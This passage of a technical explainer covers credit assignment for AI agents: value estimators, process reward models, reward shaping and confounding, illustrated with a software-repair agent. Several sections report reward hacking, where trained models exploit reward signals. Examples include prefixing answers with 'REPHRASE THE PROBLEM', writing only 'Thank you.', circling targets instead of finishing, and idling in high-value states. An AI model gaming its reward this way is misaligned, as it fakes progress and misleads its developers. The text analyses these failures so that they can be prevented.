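The simplest is Monte Carlo learning, which gives every state in a run that run's result R. The estimator then minimises either the squared error or the cross-entropy, a loss that suits probabilities:

L = Σₜ (R − V(sₜ))²

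L = −Σₜ [R log V(sₜ) + (1 − R) log(1 − V(sₜ))]

Both losses are lowest when V(s) equals the share of runs through s that succeed. A good reproduction script can therefore get a label of 0 in a failed repair without misleading the estimator, provided that the training data includes enough other runs. *FreePRM* (2025) describes an estimator called OVM that uses the squared-error loss for partial mathematical solutions.

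The weakness is that states from the same run aren't independent. AlphaGo's first value network memorised results for this reason. Wang and colleagues limited the problem by collecting many different runs for each problem, in four steps:

1. They had language models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, write 14 partial solutions per problem.
2. They picked four random points in each.
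3. From each point, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote one continuation to the end.
4. A program marked the result as correct, incorrect or incomplete.

This gave 56 results per problem. After the researchers had dropped the problems with no successes, they had 2.5 million results and more than 30 billion tokens. Their estimator, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the result after every token of the continuation. For a problem x, a partial solution y and a continuation z of length |z| with result κ, the loss is

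L = −(1/|z|) Σₕ log p(κ | x, y, z₁ … zₕ)

averaged over the training examples. The value is the probability that the estimator gives to "correct".

The loss covers only the continuation, because a single policy wrote all of it. The partial solutions came from models of different abilities, which added variety, as the imitation policy and the random move did in AlphaGo's self-play games. Every label still measures how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model does from that point.

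### Running several continuations

A more direct method is to go back to a state, finish the task K times and count the successes. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used it to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human help. They had a language model finish each solution eight times from every step, then turned the results R₁ to R_K into one of two labels:

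soft label = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

hard label = 1 if any continuation succeeds, otherwise 0

They trained the process reward model on the labels yᵢ with the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the model's score for step i.

The soft label is an unbiased estimate of the value. The hard label measures whether success is possible within K tries, and its average is 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ. In the software repair, with K = 8, the difference is large:

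| State of the repair | V(s), and average soft label | Average hard label |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has settled on the faulty function | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bug reproduced | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Attempt to reproduce the bug failed | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Agent has settled on a wrong function | 0.10 | 0.57 |

An estimator trained on hard labels would give almost the same value to a successful reproduction and a failed one, so it is a poor basis for computing credit as a change in value.

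Hard labels make more sense as a test of whether a step is correct. The Math-Shepherd researchers compared both kinds of label with their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With K = 4, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With more continuations, the hard labels agreed less often because a wrong step had more chances to reach the right answer by luck, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. The two kinds of label produced about equally good models for choosing between solutions, and the researchers used the hard ones for convenience.

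### What continuations cost

With K continuations, the standard error of a soft label is

√(V(1 − V) / K)

For a true value of 0.5 and K = 8, the standard error of a label is √(0.25 / 8), or about 0.18. The difference between two such labels has a standard error of 0.25. If a subtask raises the value by 0.05, eight continuations before it and eight after it are far too few to detect the increase.

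To measure that 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025, the two variances must add up to 0.025²:

2 × 0.25 / K = 0.000625, so K = 800

That means 800 continuations from each of the two states. Each continuation from halfway through a repair would take roughly 65,000 tokens, so crediting this one subtask would take about 105 million.

Labelling whole runs also takes a lot of computation. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) put the computation needed to collect continuation labels for mathematics at 38.8 times that needed to train an outcome reward model. For a 64-turn repair, eight continuations from every turn would use about as many tokens as 256 full attempts.

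An estimator makes this practical because it pools results from many similar states, so the noise averages out and individual labels don't have to be precise. For the same reason, one continuation from each of eight different states is usually better training data than eight from the same state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran only one continuation from each point. The figure of 800 applies to measuring a particular difference directly, for example to check the estimator. VinePPO, a method for training language models, runs continuations during training instead of using an estimator.

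Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, vary K to save computation on states that are clearly good or hopeless. They run 6 continuations from each state and add more, up to 32, where the results are still uncertain. Early agreement can mislead, though, because a state with a value of 0.30 fails six times in a row 12% of the time. They report that their process reward model helped a small language model solve 76.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But they describe using MATH500 problems to build their training data, so this isn't a clean test on new problems.

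### Bootstrapping

Temporal-difference learning needs no extra continuations, because it trains each estimate towards the next one:

L = Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))², with R in place of the last V(sₜ₊₁)

During each update, the program holds the later estimate fixed. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by moving the later estimate, which is usually based on more information, towards the earlier one.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compare their method for labelling steps to one-step bootstrapping. They ask a language model how probable the correct answer A is with and without the step s. They do the same for M wrong answers, Ã₁ to Ã_M, and subtract the average:

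score = log [p(A | q, s) / p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σₘ log [p(Ãₘ | q, s) / p(Ãₘ | q)]

Here q is the question. Suppose a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers that of each of four wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.04. The score is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91.

On a sample of 10,000 solutions, this took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than running eight continuations from each step. The resulting process reward model was also slightly better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. The scores were noisy for early steps, where the model was still far from any answer. A version that combined the scores with continuations for the first step did slightly better still and took 70% less time than continuations alone.

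The comparison with bootstrapping is loose. In temporal-difference learning, the later estimate is trained on outcomes, so its errors shrink over time. But Lee and colleagues use the language model's probabilities as they are. Their method also needs a short correct answer to which the model can assign a probability. A software repair has no such answer, since many different patches can pass the tests.

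### Step scores from an outcome reward model

An outcome reward model normally gives a single score to a finished solution. Yuan and colleagues found a way to build one whose score divides into steps automatically. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference and train the other. The score of a solution y is

r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_θ(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference would write exactly that solution, and β is a scaling constant. The loss uses only the final result:

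L = −[R log σ(r(y)) + (1 − R) log(1 − σ(r(y)))]

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a probability. Since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each step yₜ has its own share of the score:

rₜ = β log [π_θ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The researchers used β = 0.05, so a step scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, when the trained model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does.

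Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step t is

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the solution. They call this an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives more weight to the best continuations. Suppose half of the continuations score +0.05 and half score −0.05. The ordinary average is 0 and the maximum is 0.05, while qₜ is 0.022. The researchers argue that a figure between the two is an advantage, because soft labels can be too low on hard problems and hard labels are too high.

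Under this formula, the running total before the first step is zero for every problem, however hard. A value estimator would give an easy repair a starting value near 0.9 and a hard one a value near 0.1. The formula's scores can show progress within a problem, but they can't replace V(s) for comparing different problems.

In the researchers' own tests, the method picked better solutions than their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd with a fraction of the compute, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Independent results are less favourable. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested two public models built this way. Using the models to choose the best of eight solutions gave accuracies of 61.6% and 62.0%, compared with 66.2% for taking the most common answer.

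PRIME uses the same scores to train language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME updates the scoring model during policy training, using the latest batch of solutions and their final results. This helps the scores keep up with the policy, which a fixed set of labels can't do.

### Which policy the labels measure

A label from a continuation depends on the policy that wrote the continuation. In the software repair example, settling on a wrong function has a value of 0.10 because the agent rarely recovers. If a stronger agent notices the mistake half the time and moves to the right function, the value is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50. Reaching the right function is also worth 0.50 for the weaker agent described earlier, because its patches to that function pass only half the time. A wrong step can therefore get the same label as a right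 one when different agents write the continuations.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such labels match human judgements of whether a step is correct. It used hard labels and continuations from seven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The labels matched the human ones 61% to 67% of the time. The largest model's labels matched 63% of the time, slightly less often than the smallest model's, at 66%. *Math-Shepherd* had found that larger models gave better labels, but its models were older and may have corrected themselves less often.

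Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba compared three sources of labels by training a process reward model on each. The sources were eight continuations per step, a large language model that judged each step, and an existing set of human judgements. The researchers tested each model on choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The ProcessBench score, called F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

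| Source of labels | Training samples | Accuracy, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human judgements | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Labels from continuations came first at choosing solutions and last on ProcessBench. The differences in choosing solutions were small, and none of the three kinds of label beat picking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. On ProcessBench, continuations did well on school-level problems but scored 19.8 on the hardest set, compared with 44.3 for human labels.

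Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuation labels are worse for training process reward models, which is fair if the aim is to find incorrect steps. But they also point out that a value model is meant to predict whether the solution will succeed. A wrong step does no harm to the final result if the policy always corrects it, and a correct step does harm if it leads the policy into a calculation it can't finish. An estimator of the measured outcome should reflect both effects, so a low score on ProcessBench doesn't show that it has failed.

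To fix this, the researchers kept a solution only when the continuations and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it performed as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After filtering, models trained on hard labels were clearly better at finding errors than those trained on soft labels. The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

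Xie and colleagues correct the labels instead. They use a language model to check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly revises the step being labelled, and they count the continuation as a failure if it does. They then train the process reward model in rounds, replacing a label with the model's score wherever the two differ widely. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 without corrections to 44.3 with the first correction and 57.4 with both.

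These corrections have drawbacks for assigning credit. If an agent recovers from a wrong function half the time, a label that ignores the recovery underestimates its chance of passing the tests. Replacing labels with the model's own scores also weakens the link to measured results, a safeguard that Samuel's checkers program lacked. Developers may accept both drawbacks if they want to find mistakes, but to predict the outcome they should keep the original results and take continuations from the agent that will do the work.

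That agent may take too much compute to run millions of times, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues used their smallest model for every continuation. When the resulting estimator guided the search, that model's accuracy on four mathematics competitions was 45.7%, compared with 39.7% when they took the most common of 256 answers. The estimator also helped larger models, although it was trained on the smallest model's continuations. Accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 for a 14-billion-parameter one. This mismatch may partly explain why the gain shrank, but the larger models also generated fewer answers per problem and had less room to improve.

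## Turning value estimates into credit for a subtask

A subtask's credit, as defined earlier, is the value after it minus the value before it, whichever labels the estimator learned from:

credit for subtask t = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

Suppose the repair agent takes on a harder bug, and the estimator predicts a 0.40 chance that the agent's fix will pass the hidden tests. The agent reproduces the bug and finds the faulty function, then writes a clumsy patch. The tests pass anyway.

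| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Find the faulty function | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Write the patch | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Run the hidden tests | 0.70 | 1 (result) | +0.30 |

The credits add up to 0.60, which is the result minus the starting value. This happens in every run, because each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

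[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(sₙ) − V(sₙ₋₁)] + [R − V(sₙ)] = R − V(s₀)

The final +0.30 is the difference between the patch's passing result, which counts as 1, and its estimated 70% chance of passing, so no subtask gets credit for it. If the estimates are accurate, these differences average zero over many runs. An average of +0.20 for some kind of patch means the estimator is undervaluing that kind.

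The credits add up to the correct total even if the estimator is useless. Suppose it had assigned 0.20 instead of 0.80 to the state where the faulty function has been found. The credits would be +0.15, −0.35, +0.50 and +0.30, which also add up to 0.60. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual credits are correct. An error in the value at the boundary between two subtasks moves credit from one to the other.

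The total credit also depends on how hard the task looked at the start. If the initial value estimate is 0.90, the subtasks share only 0.10 when the repair succeeds and −0.90 when it fails. This assumes that the subtasks follow one another, since two subtasks done in parallel don't have separate estimates from before and after each one.

### Paying the value itself

Rewarding the agent with the change in value at each step, rather than the value of each state it reaches, prevents it from accumulating reward by idling. Suppose the agent is in a state worth 0.80 and spends ten steps rereading the same file. If each step earns the state's value, the agent collects 8, compared with 1 for finishing the repair. If each step earns the change in value, the ten idle steps earn nothing. Leaving the state and coming back also earns nothing in total, because the two changes cancel.

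Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a chess player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win. The right reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

Designers have often got this wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride around the goal indefinitely. Any penalty for moving away must have been smaller than the reward for moving closer, or circling would have earned nothing overall. The paper also describes a boat in a racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished a lap.

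### Potential-based shaping

Researchers call extra rewards that guide a learner *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which kind of shaping is safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*. For each move from state s to state s′, add this to the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is again the discount on later rewards. By the theorem, the best policy with the extra rewards is also the best policy without them.

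The proof uses the same cancellation as the sum of credits. Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the term for the end of the run is zero, every policy that starts from s₀ loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever it does on the way, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Starting the sum at any later state s gives

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

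The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best.

The proof needs several conditions:

1. The potential depends only on the state and stays fixed. If developers retrain the estimator during a run, the plus and minus terms no longer match.
2. The end term vanishes. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it is enough that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.
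3. The extra reward uses the same γ as the learner.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent moves back and forth between states with values of 0.30 and 0.80. If the developers use the plain difference in value as the reward, the agent receives 0.50 for moving up and −0.50 for moving down one step later, which is discounted to −0.45. Each round trip then has a net reward of 0.05. With γ in the formula, the net reward is −0.057.

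Credit for subtasks is the case where Φ = V and γ = 1. The finished run has a potential of zero, so the last credit is R − V(sₙ), which was the +0.30 for running the tests. If developers dropped this term because no subtask earned it, the agent's total would be V(sₙ) − V(s₀), also +0.30 in the example, whether the tests passed or failed. Its best strategy would be to write patches that the estimator scores highly.

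Because the theorem allows any potential, a bad estimator can't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to find. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping rewards produces the same updates as using the potentials as the learner's initial action values. Shaping therefore helps if the potentials are roughly right, but if they are not, the learner has to unlearn them.

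Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look best unless something more is known about the task. Without discounting, extra reward that isn't a difference in potential must add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states. In a task where the route with the smaller total is slightly better, the learner will choose the wrong one. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of this kind, and give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

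### How little value it takes to do harm

Paying the full value as a reward is an extreme mistake. Marklund and colleagues show that mixing even a little value into the reward can be disastrous. Their example has three states:

- The *common state* pays 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The *instrumental goal* pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
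- The *terminal goal* pays a large reward M, then returns the agent to the common state.

The agent should maximize its average reward per step, so it should always keep moving. The researchers then replace the reward with a mixture of (1 − β) parts reward and β parts value, where the value is that of the best policy. With M = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, and with values measured from the common state, the numbers are:

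| State | True reward | Value | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979 | 97 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990 | 999 |

An agent that keeps moving spends about 98% of its time in the common state. It averages 9.8 per step in true reward and 10.7 in the mixture. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal averages 97 per step in the mixture but −1 in true reward, the lowest possible average. Training on the mixture therefore teaches the agent to stop there.

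The same thing happens for any share of value, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. With β = 0.01, for example, the sufficient condition on M is that it exceeds 90,000.

The theorem covers only this example, and the researchers leave a general version for later work. They expect problems wherever high rewards are hard to return to and valuable but unrewarding states are easy to return to. Software repair fits this description because an agent can fix a bug only once but can reread a file any number of times.

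They also point to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a reward model learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. The reward model gave high scores for being on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues explain that this can happen because people who compare two short clips tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual training method assumes they judge only the rewards within the clips. The researchers prove that, if people compare enough single moves in this way, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

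Credit based on differences avoids the trap, because staying at the instrumental goal gives −1 plus a change in value of zero. It also matters how we compute the difference. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others showing that the exact advantage under the best policy is a safe reward, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did badly in several tasks. A plausible reason is that errors in directly predicted advantages can leave a loop with positive total credit. Subtracting two outputs of a single value estimator always gives a difference in potential, even when both outputs are wrong.

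### Good choices and bad news

As the debugger example showed, a change in value reflects both the quality of a choice and luck. The two are easiest to confuse when the subtask is meant to gather information.

Suppose an agent has two plans for a repair and can run a free test before choosing. Half the time, the test shows that plan A is certain to work. Otherwise it rules out plan A, and the agent uses plan B, which works 40% of the time. Testing first therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, while trying plan A untested succeeds with probability 0.50. If the agent tests in half of its runs and tries plan A untested in the rest, the starting value is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60, and the advantage of testing is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10.

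| What the agent did | What happened | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test | Plan A is certain to work | +0.40 |
| Ran the test | Only plan B is left | −0.20 |
| Tried plan A untested | It worked | +0.40 |
| Tried plan A untested | It failed | −0.60 |

The two credits for testing average +0.10, as they should, and the two for going ahead untested average −0.10. But in a single run, a sensible test that rules out plan A gets −0.20, while an untested attempt that happens to succeed gets +0.40. The estimator is correct that the agent's prospects got worse when plan A was ruled out, but running the test didn't cause that.

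Adding and subtracting the action value separates the two parts:

V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket is the advantage, and the second is luck, which averages zero. For the test with bad news, the total of −0.20 is an advantage of +0.10 plus luck of −0.30. A developer who wants to judge a single decision needs only the advantage, which requires an estimate of Q as well as V.

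Training can reduce the effect of luck by averaging over many runs. The credit for testing has a standard deviation of 0.30, so its average of +0.10 is two standard errors from zero after 36 runs with a test. Someone who reads the credits of a single failed run to find out what went wrong has no such average, and may conclude that the agent should stop running tests.

The value of the test also depends on how the agent uses the result. If it tried plan A whatever the result, it would succeed half the time with or without testing, so the advantage of testing would be zero. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use test results will therefore get no credit for running tests.

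### Generalised advantage estimation

The plain difference gives a subtask credit only for the change in value right after it. If the estimator is slow to recognize good work, part of the credit goes to later steps. *Generalised advantage estimation*, the method of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), also gives each step a share of the later changes. It starts from the difference at each step, including any reward r:

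δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The credit for step t is then

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ works as it does in TD(λ). When λ = 0, the credit is the plain difference. When λ = 1 and γ = 1, the later terms cancel as before and leave R − V(sₜ), the result minus the value before the step. For the repair at the start of this section, with γ = 1, the credits are:

| Subtask | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
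|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | +0.15 | +0.29 | +0.55 | +0.60 |
| Find the faulty function | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.43 | +0.45 |
| Write the patch | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The patch gets negative credit at λ = 0 and positive credit at the other settings. One run isn't enough to show which is more accurate. If 0.70 was the patch's true chance of passing, −0.10 is the correct credit and the higher figures reflect luck, but if 0.70 was too low, the higher figures are closer to the truth.

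With exact values, every setting of λ gives the same average credit, because later differences average to zero when the agent follows its usual policy. The settings differ only in how noisy the credit is. In the free-test example, detecting the benefit of testing takes 36 runs with λ = 0 and 84 with λ = 1, because λ = 1 also counts luck in carrying out plan B.

A low λ carries errors in later value estimates into the credit. At λ = 1, the credit uses only one estimate, V(sₜ), which is the same for every choice in that state. An error in it raises or lowers the credit of all the choices equally, so their order doesn't change. How high to set λ therefore depends on how much the developers trust the estimator.

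Since λ applies once per step, its effect depends on the unit of credit. With λ = 0.95 and three subtasks, most of the credit for a surprising result at the end reaches the first subtask. With 64 tool calls, only 4% reaches the first call. If each token counts as a step, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%. Long tasks therefore need either larger units or a λ very close to 1.

### Progress under a second policy

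All these credits measure progress for the agent that does the work. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that progress for a different agent can be a better training signal.

They first argue that adding a policy's own advantages doesn't change the average direction of its training. A basic training update strengthens each choice in proportion to its action value. Subtracting V(s), which is the same for every choice in a state, doesn't change the average update. The advantages are therefore already implicit in the final results, and adding α times the advantage only makes the average update 1 + α times as large. An agent's own values can still reduce the noise in training.

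The researchers therefore measure progress under a second policy μ, which they call the *prover*. They score each step by

Q_π(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a)

where π is the policy in training and A_μ is the change in the prover's chance of success. A model that they call a *process advantage verifier* predicts this change.

The prover is useful if it succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones. A very weak prover fails after both, and a very strong one succeeds after both. A simple way to get a prover of medium strength is to let the original policy make K attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, and a checker can recognize a correct answer, the chance that the best of K succeeds has the same form as the average hard label in *Math-Shepherd*:

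1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ

Suppose that a good and a bad step lead to success rates of 0.10 and 0.02 on a hard problem, and 0.50 and 0.30 on an easier one. The gap between the good and the bad step is then:

| Prover | Hard problem | Easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Best of 32 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

Hard labels can therefore be useful on problems that the agent usually fails.

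Setlur and colleagues prove that a small training update improves the policy by at least an amount proportional to

Var[A_μ(s, a)] + E[A_μ(s, a) A_π(s, a)]

where both terms are averages over the policy's own choices. The first is large when the prover distinguishes between those choices. The second is negative when the prover tends to prefer the choices that are worse for the policy. Neither term requires the prover to be stronger than the policy. The proof assumes exact values, which no trained estimator provides.

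They first tested this on a toy task in which a program had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols and got a reward only for the whole sequence. With a suitable prover, the program reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, and the researchers estimated that this training was ten times as efficient as training on results alone. Only provers of intermediate strength helped.

They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the MATH set of competition problems. In the search experiments, the program kept a fixed number of partial solutions, tried three next steps for each, and dropped all but the highest-scoring ones. This was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and using an outcome reward model to pick the best. The estimated saving in computation is 1.5 to 5 times in the paper's abstract but 5 to 10 times in a heading. Best-of-4 was a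 better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the largest model than the largest model was for itself.

In reinforcement learning, adding the credit raised accuracy by more than 7% over training with an outcome reward model alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The smallest model was the best prover for both trained policies. Its credit kept helping them even though they soon surpassed it.

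A failed version shows why the researchers rewarded the change in the prover's value rather than the value itself. When they rewarded the value, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can still solve a problem after it is rephrased, so the empty step earned a high reward even though it barely changed the value. The researchers note that rewarding the value would work equally well if each update compared all the possible steps in a state. But real training samples only a few, and a large reward for a useless step can reinforce it before the policy finds anything better.

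The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this method, even though the prover's advantage is a difference in potential. The theorem assumes that the learner counts all the later extra rewards, so that they cancel, but Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change in potential. A step that helps the prover but leads the policy into work it can't finish still earns the bonus, which had a weight α of 3 to 5 in the reinforcement learning runs. The reward for the final result counteracts this, as does choosing a prover whose preferences are close to the policy's. The researchers acknowledge having no automatic way to choose a good prover as the policy changes. Their reinforcement learning runs also used answers of at most 512 tokens, so they are weak evidence about repairs of 131,000 tokens.

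### The minimum instead of the sum

When a process reward model judges whether each step is correct, a training program has to combine the scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main reason why language models learn to exploit process reward models. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead:

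credit for step t = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it

In practice, they use a smooth version that gives the lowest scores most of the weight.

One of their examples is a solution with three planning steps, which score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, followed by six solving steps, several of them wrong. The worst scores −0.70. Summing the scores gives the first planning step a credit of +2.54 even though the solution went wrong, so training makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Models trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Taking the exact minimum gives the same step a credit of −0.70.

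The researchers trained their process reward model on human judgements of individual steps and used it to train three Qwen models. With the sum, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. With the minimum, the best saved versions of that model scored:

| Training signal | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
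|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and each of the others scored 60.0. The results on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence for the combination, which matched or beat both alternatives on all five benchmarks. Training with step scores also reached the same MATH500 accuracy as training with final answers alone in about 30% as many updates.

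Using the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues used step scores alone, the model had learned by update 270 to write nothing, or something irrelevant such as "Thank you." The process reward model scored such a step highly because it had no way to detect that no solution would follow. Checking the final answer for one problem in ten stopped this. In a run with doubled step scores, however, the checker began to wrongly accept long, repetitive answers, which caused training to break down within five updates.

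The objection to summing scores doesn't apply to credits based on changes in value. The sum of correctness scores can grow as a solution gets longer. Changes in value always sum to R − V(s₀) if the final result is included, so an agent can't increase the total by adding steps that look good.

Taking the minimum also treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. That suits a proof, where one false step can invalidate everything after it, but an agent repairing software can often undo a mistake. In the repair at the start of this section, the clumsy patch received the lowest credit, −0.10. Taking the minimum would also give −0.10 to the reproduction script and the search for the function, even though both worked and the tests passed.

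## Telling what caused the result from what merely predicted it

A value estimator can predict results accurately and still assign the wrong credit. This happens when something affects both the agent's choice and the result but is missing from the recorded state. Statisticians call such a factor a *confounder*.

Suppose half of an agent's repair tasks are hard and half are easy. Before submitting a patch, the agent sometimes verifies it by writing extra tests and fixing whatever they turn up. This helps on both kinds of task, but the agent mostly does it on hard ones:

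| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without verification | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Success rate with verification | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Share of tasks that the agent verifies | 80% | 10% |

The agent verifies 900 of 2,000 tasks, 800 hard and 100 easy, and 495 of them (55%) succeed. It leaves the other 1,100 unverified, 200 hard and 900 easy, and 870 of them (79%) succeed.

If the recorded state omits difficulty, an accurate estimator gives every task a value of 0.68 before the choice. The value then rises to 0.79 if the agent doesn't verify and falls to 0.55 if it does, so verification gets a credit of −0.13, although it raises the success rate by 0.125 on average. An agent that learned from this credit would stop verifying, and its overall success rate would fall from 68% to 60%.

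Recording each task's difficulty would fix this. Hard tasks would then have a value of 0.46 before the choice, and verifying them would get a credit of +0.04, while skipping the check would get −0.16. More data wouldn't help, because the estimator already predicts correctly that 55% of the verified tasks succeed.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that an action was good in expectation if the true expected value rises after it. This holds only if the expected value accounts for everything that influenced the choice. If the estimator receives everything the agent read, and only random sampling determines whether a patch is verified, then verified and unverified runs from the same state are comparable. They are not comparable if the estimator receives a shortened transcript, or if a person who knows the code decides which patches to verify. Even with the full transcript, an estimator can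 be wrong if it hasn't learned to recognize hard tasks.

Pooling runs from several versions of an agent has the same effect. Suppose an old version verifies 20% of its patches and succeeds 40% of the time, while a new one verifies 80% and succeeds 70% of the time. Even if verification doesn't change either version's success rate, runs in an equal mix of the two succeed 64% of the time with verification and 46% without it.

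### Running both alternatives from the same state

The direct way to measure what verification does is to save the state just before it, then finish the task once with verification and once without. Zhang defines the quantity that this measures as

Δ = E[R after a − R after a′ | same state, same protocol]

Here a is the action in question and a′ is the alternative. Suppose we pair a run that takes a with a run that takes a′. Zhang's first result is that the average difference between the paired runs is an unbiased estimate of Δ, provided that both runs start from the same state, both actions are possible there, and both runs follow the same protocol. The protocol covers everything after the action, including the policy that finishes the task, the time limit, the tests and the sources of randomness.

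The credit for verification depends on what it is compared with. On hard tasks, the credit is 0.20 compared with submitting the patch unverified, but only 0.04 compared with the agent's usual behaviour, which already includes verifying 80% of the time. Both figures are correct, so a developer who reports credit has to state the comparison.

With independent runs, it takes about 46 pairs on hard tasks for the gain of 0.20 to be two standard errors from zero. Giving both runs in a pair the same random events can reduce the number of pairs needed without changing the average gain. If verification then only turned failures into successes, 16 pairs would be enough.

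Logged runs can also give the right answer, but Zhang points out that matching their states is not enough. Logged data must meet two further conditions:

1. *Exchangeability*: among runs in the same recorded state, the choice is unrelated to how well either option would have turned out.
2. *Positivity*: both options have some chance of occurring in that state. If the agent verified every hard task, the log would contain no unverified hard tasks for comparison.

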